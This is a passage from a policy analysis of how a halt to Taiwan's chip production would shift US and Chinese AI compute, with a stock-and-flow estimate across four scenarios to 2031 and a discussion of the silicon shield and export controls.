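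So far the policy has hardly slowed TSMC's Arizona fabs. TSMC began 3-nanometre production in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and will begin it in Arizona almost five years later. The third Arizona fab could conflict with the policy. If it starts making 2-nanometre chips in 2028, Taiwan will just be starting the next full generation, A14, so Arizona would be one generation behind. N-1 allows that, but N-2 doesn't unless officials count A16 as a separate generation. AMD also plans to use A14 in Arizona eventually, but neither AMD nor TSMC has given a date.

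### Half of production by 2029

President Trump expects the United States to have 50 percent of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in January 2029, and points to TSMC's plans in Arizona. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference in time, and mentions shortages of labour and water. (Water may be the easier of the two, as TSMC expects a plant that recycles at least 90 percent of its water to be ready in 2028.)

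Construction times alone nearly rule out the target. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and the second will take almost five. At the pace of those two fabs, the fifth would start volume production between mid-2030 and late 2031.

TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once the whole site is finished, which is also less than half. It gave that figure before adding $100 billion to the plan, so the share may rise. But in October it was still planning 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, counted 16 built or planned on the island and said the United States could never match that number, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*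 (2026).

In the best-known outside forecast, the Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association expected in 2024 that the United States would have 28 percent of the world's capacity for advanced logic in 2032, and 14 percent of capacity for all chips. The 28 percent figure may now be too low because TSMC has since added $200 billion to its plans, but 2032 is three years after Trump's deadline.

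The goal of half would be more realistic if it meant half of the chips that Americans use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the goal that way in 2025, when he proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of America's supply. Taiwan rejected the idea. The tariff allowance in the 2026 agreement implies that a company would make 40 percent of its American supply in America, since it would import 1.5 wafers for every one it makes there.

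By January 2029, Arizona should have two TSMC fabs in volume production, perhaps a third starting up, and its first advanced packaging. The United States could then finish some of its own AI chips even if Taiwan shipped nothing, as long as South Korea still supplied the memory.

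## Who would get new AI chips after a change of control

If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, the AI chips already in data centres would keep working, and the United States would keep its lead at first because it has most of them. But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing so fast that chips made over the next few years matter more than those that exist now. Those new chips would go mainly to countries that still had factories.

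A simple model can give rough estimates of this. The results are only illustrative, because several of the inputs are little better than guesses and the model leaves out damage to data centres, power shortages and the recession that a war would cause.

### A stock-and-flow estimate

Each side's computing power next year equals what it has now, minus the chips it retires, plus its share of what each region's factories make:

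S(next year) = (1 − d) × S + a × T + b × E + c × C

Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | A side's stock at the end of 2026 | United States 40, China 3.5, others 11.5 |
| d | Share of the stock retired each year | 20% |
| T | Taiwan's yearly output | 50 in 2027, then growing 60% a year |
| E | Output elsewhere, outside Taiwan and China | 3 in 2027, then doubling each year |
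| C | Output of factories in mainland China | 1 in 2027, then doubling each year |
| a, b, c | The side's share of T, E and C | Depends on the case |

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so about 13 million were added in 2025. If sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, or slightly faster, they will add about 35 million in 2026 and bring the total to 55 million.

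The estimate divides the stock by location, because a government can most easily control the chips on its own territory. According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, so the estimate assigns the country about 40 million.

China's starting stock is harder to estimate. Chinese companies had legally acquired about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Huawei is making about 0.9 million in 2026. Nanos and colleagues say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have also ended up in China. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 1.3 million. The three amounts add up to 3.2 million, and smaller Chinese designers and licensed H200s could account for the rest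 of the 3.5 million. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the restricted chips, $10 billion worth, which at the price of a B300 would be under 600,000 H100-equivalents.

AI chips have been used to train the strongest models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and they can do easier work after that. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes only three years. Retiring 20 percent of chips a year corresponds to an average life of five years.

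Growth of 60 percent a year is well below Taiwan's recent rate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, projects that growth in the world's total will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography.

The 3 million for factories elsewhere, about 6 percent of output outside China in 2027, is what TSMC's first Arizona fab could make with a quarter of its wafers if someone could package the dies. Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race* puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at about 90 percent, which would leave slightly more, about 10 percent, for factories elsewhere.

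The path assumed here has Chinese factories making 8 million H100-equivalents in 2030, below the 12 to 18 million that Epoch AI considers possible for Huawei under optimistic assumptions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. This roughly fits the assumed path, on which Chinese factories make 3 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 2028 combined.

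### Four cases to the end of 2031

The cases differ in what happens to Taiwan's output from January 2027:

- **No change.** Taiwan's factories grow as planned, and China gets 2 percent of the chips made outside the mainland, through licences and smuggling.
- **Taiwan stops.** The factories make nothing for anyone through 2031.
- **China runs the factories badly.** After a year's stoppage they produce 10 percent of Taiwan's 2026 output, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents a year, all for China.
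- **Settlement.** Output continues as planned, but Beijing directs 30 percent of it to Chinese companies. This is slightly more than the 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that came from China before the export controls.

In every case, China keeps all the chips its mainland factories make. The United States gets three-quarters of the chips that don't go to China, and other countries get the remaining quarter.

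| Millions of H100-equivalents | United States | China | Others | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, end of 2026 | 40 (73%) | 3.5 (6%) | 11.5 (21%) | 55 |
| No change, end of 2031 | 538 (71%) | 42 (6%) | 179 (24%) | 758 |
| Taiwan stops | 72 (59%) | 28 (22%) | 24 (19%) | 124 |
| China runs the factories badly | 72 (54%) | 38 (28%) | 24 (18%) | 134 |
| Settlement | 406 (54%) | 218 (29%) | 135 (18%) | 758 |

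(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

If Taiwan's chip production stops, the American stock of AI chips falls from 40 million to 34 million in the first year and 32 million in the second, then recovers to 35 million in the third. It doesn't grow substantially until 2030. Over those first three years, China's stock grows from 3.5 million to 8 million. The American lead shrinks from 11 to 1 at the start to about 4 to 1 at the end of 2029 and 2.6 to 1 two years later.

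Even the small early decline in the American stock is probably too pessimistic. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so most AI chips are new. In this estimate, factories made nearly nine-tenths of the 2026 stock in the previous two years. Few of those chips would wear out by 2028, and owners who couldn't replace them would have good reason to keep them running. Epoch AI also assumes a delay of about three months between sale and use, so roughly a fifth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't yet running. Working computing power would therefore keep rising for a while after the last shipment from Taiwan.

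The change shows up much sooner in new chips. With no disruption, China gets about 4 percent of the new computing power in 2027. If Taiwan's factories stop, China gets 25 percent, because Chinese factories make 1 million of the 4 million H100-equivalents that the world still produces. China gets no additional chips and loses its smuggled ones, but its share rises because everyone else loses far more.

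The last two cases end with almost the same shares, but China's computing power differs greatly between them. If China runs the captured factories badly, it has 38 million H100-equivalents in 2031, fewer than it would have had with no disruption. In a settlement it has 218 million, about five times as many as with no change.

A smaller American lead in computing power would matter less for AI research than for running finished models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the current lead at about 9 to 1, close to the 11 to 1 assumed here. Parrack argues that research speeds up less than proportionally with computing power, so a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival may do research only about 1.9 times as fast. On those figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If the same relation held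 between countries, a fall from 11 to 1 to 2.6 to 1 would cut the American advantage in research speed from about 3.4-fold to 1.6-fold. In running finished models, twice the chips can do about twice the work, so the United States would lose most of its advantage.

### When China would overtake the United States

China doesn't pass the United States in any of the four cases. Three assumptions could change that.

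Whether the United States or China has more AI chips depends most on production outside Taiwan and China. If Taiwan stops production and nobody else outside China makes AI chips, the American stock shrinks to 13 million by the end of 2031, and China overtakes it during that year with 28 million. This could happen if a war also cut off South Korean memory, since dies made in Arizona are useless without it. In the analyst's theory that Tom's Hardware reported, an invasion would also remove South Korean chipmakers from competition. The United States stays ahead if factories outside Taiwan and China produce more than about a quarter of the output assumed here.

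If China's output grew 2.5-fold a year instead of doubling, it would make about 16 million H100-equivalents in 2030, within Epoch AI's optimistic range. It would then have 58 million in 2031, still fewer than the 72 million in the United States. Growth of about 2.7-fold a year would bring it level. Another summary of the same Epoch AI research suggests that such growth is conceivable. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in total production until 2030. Taken literally, that means Huawei would make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2030, as many as Nvidia makes now. But the detailed forecast is lower, and Chinese memory makers would have to meet nearly all their targets to support even the lower figure.

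The third assumption is how much of Taiwan's output China can use. In the settlement case, China catches up by 2031 if Beijing directs about 47 percent of Taiwan's output to Chinese companies. If China captures the factories by force, they would have to run at about 45 percent of their 2026 output for China to catch up by then, which is very unlikely without foreign parts.

Even the 10 percent used in the table may be generous. An Ascend 950DT has half the computing power of an H100 and uses four memory stacks, so making 3.4 million H100-equivalents of them a year would take about 27 million stacks. That is more than 20 times the 1.2 million used earlier to illustrate China's output in 2026, though slower memory or a captured Micron factory could make up some of the difference.

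The retirement rate has little effect on the American lead. If chips last three years on average instead of five, the lead in 2031 is 2.4 to 1 instead of 2.6 to 1. The difference is small because chips wear out on both sides, and most of each side's chips are new by then.

Only a stoppage of several years, or a lasting change in who gets the chips, would shift the balance between the US and China much. If Taiwan makes no chips in 2027 and then resumes its planned growth a year late, the American share is back at 71 percent by 2031. The world has about a third less computing power than it would have had, but neither country has gained much on the other.

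### US controls with little left to export

A rule against selling Nvidia's chips to China has little effect when Nvidia has almost none to sell. The January 2026 licences would probably end automatically under their condition on foundry capacity. Beijing might quickly drop its objection to H200s. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong in November are already on territory that Beijing controls, and they would raise China's starting stock by about 17 percent.

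Washington would have more reason to restrict sales to friendly countries. To keep chips made in Arizona in the country, it would need something like the worldwide licence requirement in the repealed AI Diffusion Rule, but the aim would be to prevent a shortage rather than to deny technology to an adversary. The United States has restricted other exports for this reason, banning most crude oil exports from 1975 to 2015 after the Arab oil embargo.

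Controls on chipmaking equipment would become more important, because the side that expanded its remaining factories fastest would gain most. TSMC's plants in Taiwan would no longer be buying ASML's machines, so ASML could sell them to factories in Arizona, South Korea and Japan, and could sell the less advanced ones to China if governments allowed it. Controls on South Korean memory chips would matter just as much, because Huawei has too few of its own.

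Controls on the use of existing chips would also matter more. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that Chinese companies will use the equivalent of 1 million H100s through foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The second figure is nearly as large as China's starting stock in this estimate, and the chips are in countries that Washington can pressure. After a loss of Taiwan, the November 2026 rule on data centres could therefore deprive Chinese companies of more computing power than any remaining ban on sales.

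A threat to withhold new chips would have little effect on a data-centre operator in Malaysia that expects none for years. Smuggling would also become more profitable as prices rose, and used chips from American data centres might become worth stealing.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes two directions for US policy: bargaining with China over technology, or strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power. Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely. A long stoppage at Taiwan's chip factories would mostly rule out bargaining, because the United States would have few chips to offer.

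A settlement would pose a harder problem, because Washington would have to decide whether to keep supplying factories that partly served China. If it accepted the 30 percent diversion, the United States would have 406 million H100-equivalents in 2031 and China 218 million. If it organised an embargo that stopped the factories completely, those figures would fall to 72 million and 28 million. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power would rise from 1.9 to 2.6, but the United States would lose more than 80 percent of its own. If China kept the factories running at a tenth of their 2026 output despite the embargo, the ratio would be 1.9, the same as without an embargo.

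### Rationing the remaining chips

The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If Taiwan stopped making chips, the 3 million H100-equivalents made elsewhere in 2027 would equal about 1.3 million B300s, worth about $52 billion at roughly $40,000 each. Not all of the $670 billion goes on chips, but buyers would still have several times the money needed to buy all of these at today's prices. Without rationing, the price would rise until most buyers gave up.

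The US government's main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate scarce goods and make companies fill defence orders first, as long as Congress keeps renewing those powers. In April 2020 the government used the act to keep scarce medical masks in the country. It could use the act to direct TSMC's and Intel's plants in Arizona, but not Samsung's plants in South Korea.

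**The military** would almost certainly get chips first, but would probably take only a small share. One percent of the American stock is 400,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Colossus 1, one of the largest data centres of 2025. The military could use existing commercial data centres for much of its work. But it also needs processors for radar, aircraft and communications, which could compete with AI chips for wafers made in Arizona. Apple's phone chips would compete for those wafers too, but a government that ranked orders by importance would surely give them lower priority.

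**The cloud companies** would be in the strongest commercial position. They own most of the existing AI chips and have long-standing orders with Nvidia and TSMC. Even in 2026, with Taiwan producing at full speed, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI. In a real shortage, a company that had planned to replace its H100s could keep them and rent them out at a high price.

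**The AI labs** mostly rent their computing power, so those not owned by a cloud company would depend on the cloud companies. They could still grow for a while by taking computing power from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their computing power quadruples every year while the world's stock triples, and their share rises from 20 percent to roughly 80 percent in about five years. If the world's stock stopped growing, the same fourfold growth would bring them to 80 percent in one year. After that, they could grow only as fast as new chips arrived.

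Owners of AI chips do give up computing power for enough money. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Meta could also free up a lot of computing power. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outside estimates suggest that about half its AI compute served recommendation systems rather than its most advanced models. Moving those chips to other work would cost Meta advertising revenue, so it would need to be paid well or ordered to do it.

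Smaller AI companies and universities would probably lose the most. They have neither their own chips nor the money to outbid OpenAI, and they are harder to present as essential to national defence. A government could reserve some computing power for them, but in a war more urgent needs would compete for it.

**Allies** have more bargaining power than their small share of AI chips suggests. If the United States kept every chip made outside Taiwan and China, it would have 92 million H100-equivalents in 2031 instead of 72 million, and the rest of the world would have under 4 million instead of 24 million. But South Korea makes most of the memory, the Netherlands controls the EUV machines and Japan makes the photoresist. They probably wouldn't keep supplying American factories without getting chips in return. The United States therefore seems more likely to agree to share the chips than to keep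 them all, at least with countries whose products the factories can't run without.

### Europe, the Gulf, India and Taiwan

Countries without that bargaining power could end up with data centres they have no chips for. In the stoppage case, countries outside the United States and China get a combined 2.25 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 2028. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, that would fill about 2.5 gigawatts of data centres, but Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts in very large announced projects outside Europe, the United States and China.

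**Europe** has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 projects that its AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37 percent of the total in France. It also notes that chip factories already run near full capacity, so any chip Europe gets is one that somebody else doesn't. Competition for chips would be much harsher after a loss of Taiwan. ASML gives Europe something to trade, but the Dutch government controls its exports and might negotiate only for the Netherlands, leaving out France and Germany.

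**The Gulf states** have money, energy and permission to build quickly. The United Arab Emirates has announced a 5-gigawatt site, and Saudi Arabia has announced three sites totaling 3.5 gigawatts. These advantages are worth much less when chips are scarce than when electricity is, and the Gulf makes no part of a chip that would be hard to replace. However, the region's investors matter to American AI companies. In its analysis of the war in Iran, Epoch AI lists direct attacks and a loss of Gulf funding among the risks to AI, but concludes that even a long conflict there wouldn't matter hugely to the industry unless it escalated dramatically. If Taiwan stopped making chips, the Gulf states might buy shares in American companies to secure access to chips.

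A settlement would give Gulf governments another possible supplier. If Beijing controlled part of TSMC's output, it could offer them chips without American conditions. That would weaken US influence in the region more than Huawei can today, because Huawei has few chips to spare.

**India** has announced three sites, of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts. It would face much the same shortage with less money. Its first big chip factory, a project of the Tata group and Taiwan's PSMC, is designed for 28-nanometre and older chips, so it can't replace any of Taiwan's AI processors. India could still run existing models by renting computing power from American companies, and its programmers would benefit from any move towards smaller models. But it would have even less say than now over who could use the strongest models.

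**Taiwan** would lose access to the chips it makes in most of these cases. In a blockade, its data centres would compete with hospitals and homes for electricity. Taiwanese server companies with factories in Mexico or the United States could keep operating with whatever chips they could get. Under a settlement, BIS might treat Taiwanese companies as Chinese, and a firm in Taipei could then need an American licence to buy an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan. Chipmakers in Arizona and Japan would compete to hire Taiwan's engineers, and the number who could leave would affect how fast the rest of the world recovered.

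### Other forecasts and scenarios

For the case without a crisis, Europe 2031 puts the US share of the world's AI compute in 2031 at slightly less than 70 percent, China's at about 15 percent, Europe's at about 5 percent and everyone else's at 11 percent. The US share is close to the 71 percent estimated here, but China's is more than twice the estimate here. Most of the difference arises because Europe 2031 measures computing power by the electricity it uses, and Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. By that measure, China already has about 11 percent, compared with 5 percent in H100-equivalents.

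*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, and could turn an American lead into a decisive Chinese one. The estimate here also has the West hurt more, but it puts China ahead only if nobody outside China makes new chips, and then not until 2031. *Superintelligence Strategy* nearly assumes this, since it says an invasion would remove the West's access to new AI chips. That was easier to defend in early 2025, when TSMC's first Arizona fab had only just started production and its packaging plants there were still only planned.

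*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. In some games China seizes TSMC's factories, which sets Western AI companies back significantly but helps China only in the cases where it manages to restart production. This is consistent with China's rise from 6 to 22 percent in the stoppage case. The game's organisers describe China's own resources, which a stoppage doesn't increase, while China's percentage also rises when everyone else's resources shrink. The game shows how players reason and isn't meant to predict quantities.

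Two older or less formal sources expect other manufacturers to replace Taiwan's output. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that production would move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants "in the medium term". The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report estimating that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, though the post describes its own thoughts as mostly speculation. If factories elsewhere matched Taiwan's 2026 output by 2029 and then increased production by 60 percent a year, the American lead in 2031 would be almost 5 to 1 instead of 2.6 to 1. But TSMC's chief executive says that moving a design to another foundry takes three to five years, which is hard to reconcile with catching up in 20 months.

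Readers of *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario of rapid AI progress, have asked how a war would change it. A commenter in *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* wants the scenario's compute forecast revised for a world in which China ends up with about as much computing power as the United States. Reaching that level would require either a collapse of chip production in South Korea and Arizona or much faster Chinese growth than most forecasts expect, and would take about five years in either case. In the original scenario, the decisive events happen by 2028, when the United States would still have about six times as much computing power as China even if Taiwan had made no chips for two years.

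Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, tries to rework that timeline. It starts from the *AI 2027* forecast's view that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and most of the rest from more computing power. On that view, a freeze in chip supply would slow AI progress without stopping it. But the slowdown could be greater than half, because testing better algorithms requires experiments that run on the same chips.

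## Whether chips make a war over Taiwan more or less likely

The Australian journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. He argued that Taiwan's chip factories protect the island because an attack would damage economies everywhere, including China's. Taiwan's leaders have adopted the term and, according to Defense Priorities, sometimes claim that the factories deter an invasion and make American help more certain.

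Since then, the United States has cut most Chinese designers off from TSMC's advanced lines, and TSMC has started building factories in Arizona. Analysts disagree about whether these changes make war more likely. Some doubt that chips ever mattered much to Beijing, while others fear that they have become a reason to attack.

### The silicon shield

The argument has four steps:

1. China and the United States both need chips from Taiwan.
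2. A war or blockade would stop the factories.
3. China's leaders would expect heavy losses and hold back.
4. The United States would fight to protect its supply, and China's leaders know it.

The first two steps of the argument are sound, and the third is partly right. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to hurt China's economy badly, which any government would want to avoid. But governments sometimes accept such risks, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the main buyer of its gas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023) calls the chip industry "a brake to hostilities" that doesn't reduce China's desire to control Taiwan. It predicts that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage.

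The fourth step is the weakest, because the factories would probably stop during a war even if China lost. Dependence on Taiwan therefore gives Washington a reason to prevent a war, which it could do by arming the island or by pressing Taipei to make concessions. In 2026, during the chip shortage, President Trump suggested that a major arms package for Taiwan could depend on progress in relations with China, according to the Taipei Times.

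*From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (Ketagalan Media, 2026) draws a warning for Taiwan from the American Civil War. When the war began in 1861, British mills got most of their cotton from the South, and Confederate leaders expected that to bring Britain in on their side. Britain stayed neutral, used up its stocks and bought more from India and Egypt. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than cotton, but Ketagalan Media argues that the more indispensable Taiwan becomes, the harder other countries similarly try to rely on it less.

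Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, makes the case for the shield most openly. In June he called the island an "irreplaceable strategic partner for Washington" (Lin, 2026, *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*). In November he wrote in Foreign Affairs that Taiwan was "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). A State Department spokesperson replied by praising trade ties and TSMC's extra $100 billion in Arizona, but did not promise to defend Taiwan.

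Americans disagree about how much Taiwan matters to them. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country trying to win the AI race can't let its main rival control the industry behind it. In Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, Jennifer Kavanagh argues that the United States can protect its core interests without preserving Taiwan's autonomy. She cites Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, who called Taiwan "very important" but not "existential". In a Brookings collection of five papers on the subject (2026), this disagreement shaped the recommendations at least as much as the writers' views on how likely a war is.

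Lin's approach also carries a risk. Ryan Hass, a Taiwan specialist at Brookings, warned in the Taipei Times in 2023 that treating the island as a strategic asset is "an accelerant to conflict", because it makes Taiwan a prize for the United States and China to fight over. If Beijing concludes that Washington needs Taiwan too much to accept unification on any terms, it has less reason to wait.

Pham and Scholten think TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers is what protects Taiwan, and that the usual account of the shield overlooks this. A conqueror can pump oil from a captured field but can't run TSMC's most advanced production lines without those suppliers. They call this supply network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They argue that China would have more reason to invade if TSMC needed only Taiwanese suppliers. Their research found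 that trade still discourages armed conflict, but that the total amount matters less than whether a country can replace what it buys.

The testudo discourages an invader who wants working factories. It doesn't discourage one who would be satisfied if they stopped.

### How export controls change what China would lose

Jensen Huang argues for selling chips to China mostly as a way to keep programmers on American technology, but others add a military argument. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that Washington should let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and use TSMC, while restricting chipmaking equipment. China would then have a stake in TSMC's survival. If China were cut off, it would lose less when the factories stopped, so the threat of losing them would deter it less.

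For AI alone, the rough estimate for 2031 supports Thompson. If chip production in Taiwan stopped completely, the United States would lose 87 percent of the AI compute it would otherwise have had, and China would lose 33 percent. Without any export controls, the two losses would be much closer in size.

The controls have removed much of the deterrent created by China's reliance on Taiwan for AI chips, but rather little of it elsewhere, because China's wider economy still depends heavily on Taiwan. Chinese factories put Taiwanese chips into phones, computers and cars, many of them for foreign brands, and most of those chips are not AI chips. In its latest estimates, published in 2026 after more than three years of controls, Bloomberg still puts China's loss in a blockade at nearly three times the American loss as a share of GDP.

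Pham and Scholten worry more about the long run, because the controls also push China to replace its foreign suppliers. They would limit the controls to technology with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) likewise points out that states can reroute a network over time if a rival exploits its control of an important part of it.

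Pham and Scholten assume that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over many years, and they admit that their conclusion depends on this. If the risk is concentrated in the next few years, slowing China's progress now could be worth more than keeping China dependent later.

Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a case for tighter controls as a deterrent in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*. He asked whether the United States and its allies should restrict chipmaking tools, even for older chips, so that China has to keep importing chips, and warned that this could be costly for American companies. Thompson and Pottinger both want China to lack the machines and keep needing the chips, so their positions are closer than they seem. Since November 2026, American policy has withheld many of the machines as well as TSMC's advanced chips,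 a combination neither of them recommended.

The United States also can't restore China's dependence on Taiwan by itself. The Chinese government left most of the licensed H200s in Hong Kong and considered barring its companies from using foreign foundries. Even if the United States dropped its controls, China would probably still limit how much its AI companies relied on Taiwan.

### AI as a motive for an attack

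Most warnings that chips could cause a war used to be about capture: China would take TSMC and use it. Since the factories would probably fail without foreign supplies, Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls them a "hollow prize". A newer argument is that China might attack to stop the United States from getting the chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, give the fullest version:

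1. The country that leads in AI may gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. The American lead depends on chips from Taiwan that China can't buy in quantity or make itself.
3. Stopping the factories would therefore slow the United States more than China.
4. This will be less true once factories in Arizona can work without Taiwan, probably not before 2030, so China has a reason to act sooner.

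They don't predict an attack. They expect politics to remain the most important factor for Beijing, and they list reasons for it to wait, including a weak economy and corruption scandals in the army. But they fear that AI could tip a decision that was already close.

The second and third steps fit what is known about chip production, but much less is known about whether China's leaders believe the first. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing seems more interested in applications such as robotics and may be betting that talk of human-level AI is overblown. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Those views could change as the models improve. Chinese leaders may also take the idea more seriously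 because the US government wrote "super intelligence" into its export rules.

Even a leader who accepted all four steps would face a timing problem, because existing American chips would keep running after an attack on the factories. After two years without new chips from Taiwan, the United States would still have about six times as much AI compute as China. If superintelligence were two years away, the attack would come too late to prevent it. If it were 15 years away, China could wait for its own factories to improve, and the United States would have time to replace Taiwan's. The motive is strongest if Beijing expects the decisive period to begin in perhaps three to seven years. Leaders would need a lot of confidence in a very uncertain forecast to start a war on that basis.

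China's leaders would also have less drastic options. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. They expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage such projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threats range from spying and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and the paper mentions insiders who might tamper with chip factories. Corrupting a few of the recipes that control a TSMC fab's machines could ruin months of wafers without any military action. But such sabotage wouldn't stop supply for years, and if TSMC traced it to China, it could cause the crisis it was meant to avoid.

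Critics agree that the danger is real but reject the proposed remedy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it likely to provoke a war between great powers. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, the side that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack first. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather stop if each could trust the other to stop too. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war.

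Burdette and Demelash are less alarmed in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think a preventive war over human-level AI is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on it than to stop a rival from getting one. By that reasoning, a Chinese attack on Taiwan before an American breakthrough would be the less likely kind of preventive war.

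Japan in 1941 is the obvious precedent. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had enough oil in stock for perhaps two years and decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies before its stocks ran out. Drawing on cases like this one, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that a dependent country may go to war if it expects to lose access.

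China's position differs from Japan's in two ways. China can't expect to run TSMC's best factories if it captured them, whereas Japan could pump the oil it captured. And China's armed forces can use chips that Chinese companies make, whereas Japan's navy could not have sailed without oil. But Copeland's point about expectations still applies. China has more reason to wait if it expects the controls to loosen than if it expects them to tighten every year.

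### An older and political claim

Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in September 2026 that the AI race is changing Taiwan's importance "less for Beijing than it is for Washington". China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there, and Xi has tied his personal legacy to unification. Hsiao also cites the proposed ban on foreign foundries, arguing that if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chips, China would hardly be preparing its AI industry to do without them.

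Chinese law supports her view. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 calls for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major incident would lead to secession, or if the chances of peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". None of these conditions mentions technology. According to the Chinese account summarised in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

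China's actions are better evidence than its statements, and the past few years provide a rough test. If chip controls made Beijing more willing to use force, you would expect military pressure on Taiwan to increase after they took effect.

| Date | Event | Beijing's main response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | US cuts Huawei off from TSMC | Tax breaks for Chinese chipmakers; rules for blacklisting foreign companies |
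| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Large exercises around the island, with missiles fired over it |
| October 2022 | First US controls on AI chips | Complaint to the World Trade Organization; later, limits on Micron's sales and on exports of two chipmaking metals |
| May 2024 | Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, takes office | Two days of exercises around the island |
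| December 2024 | US controls on high-bandwidth memory | Ban on exports of three metals to the United States |

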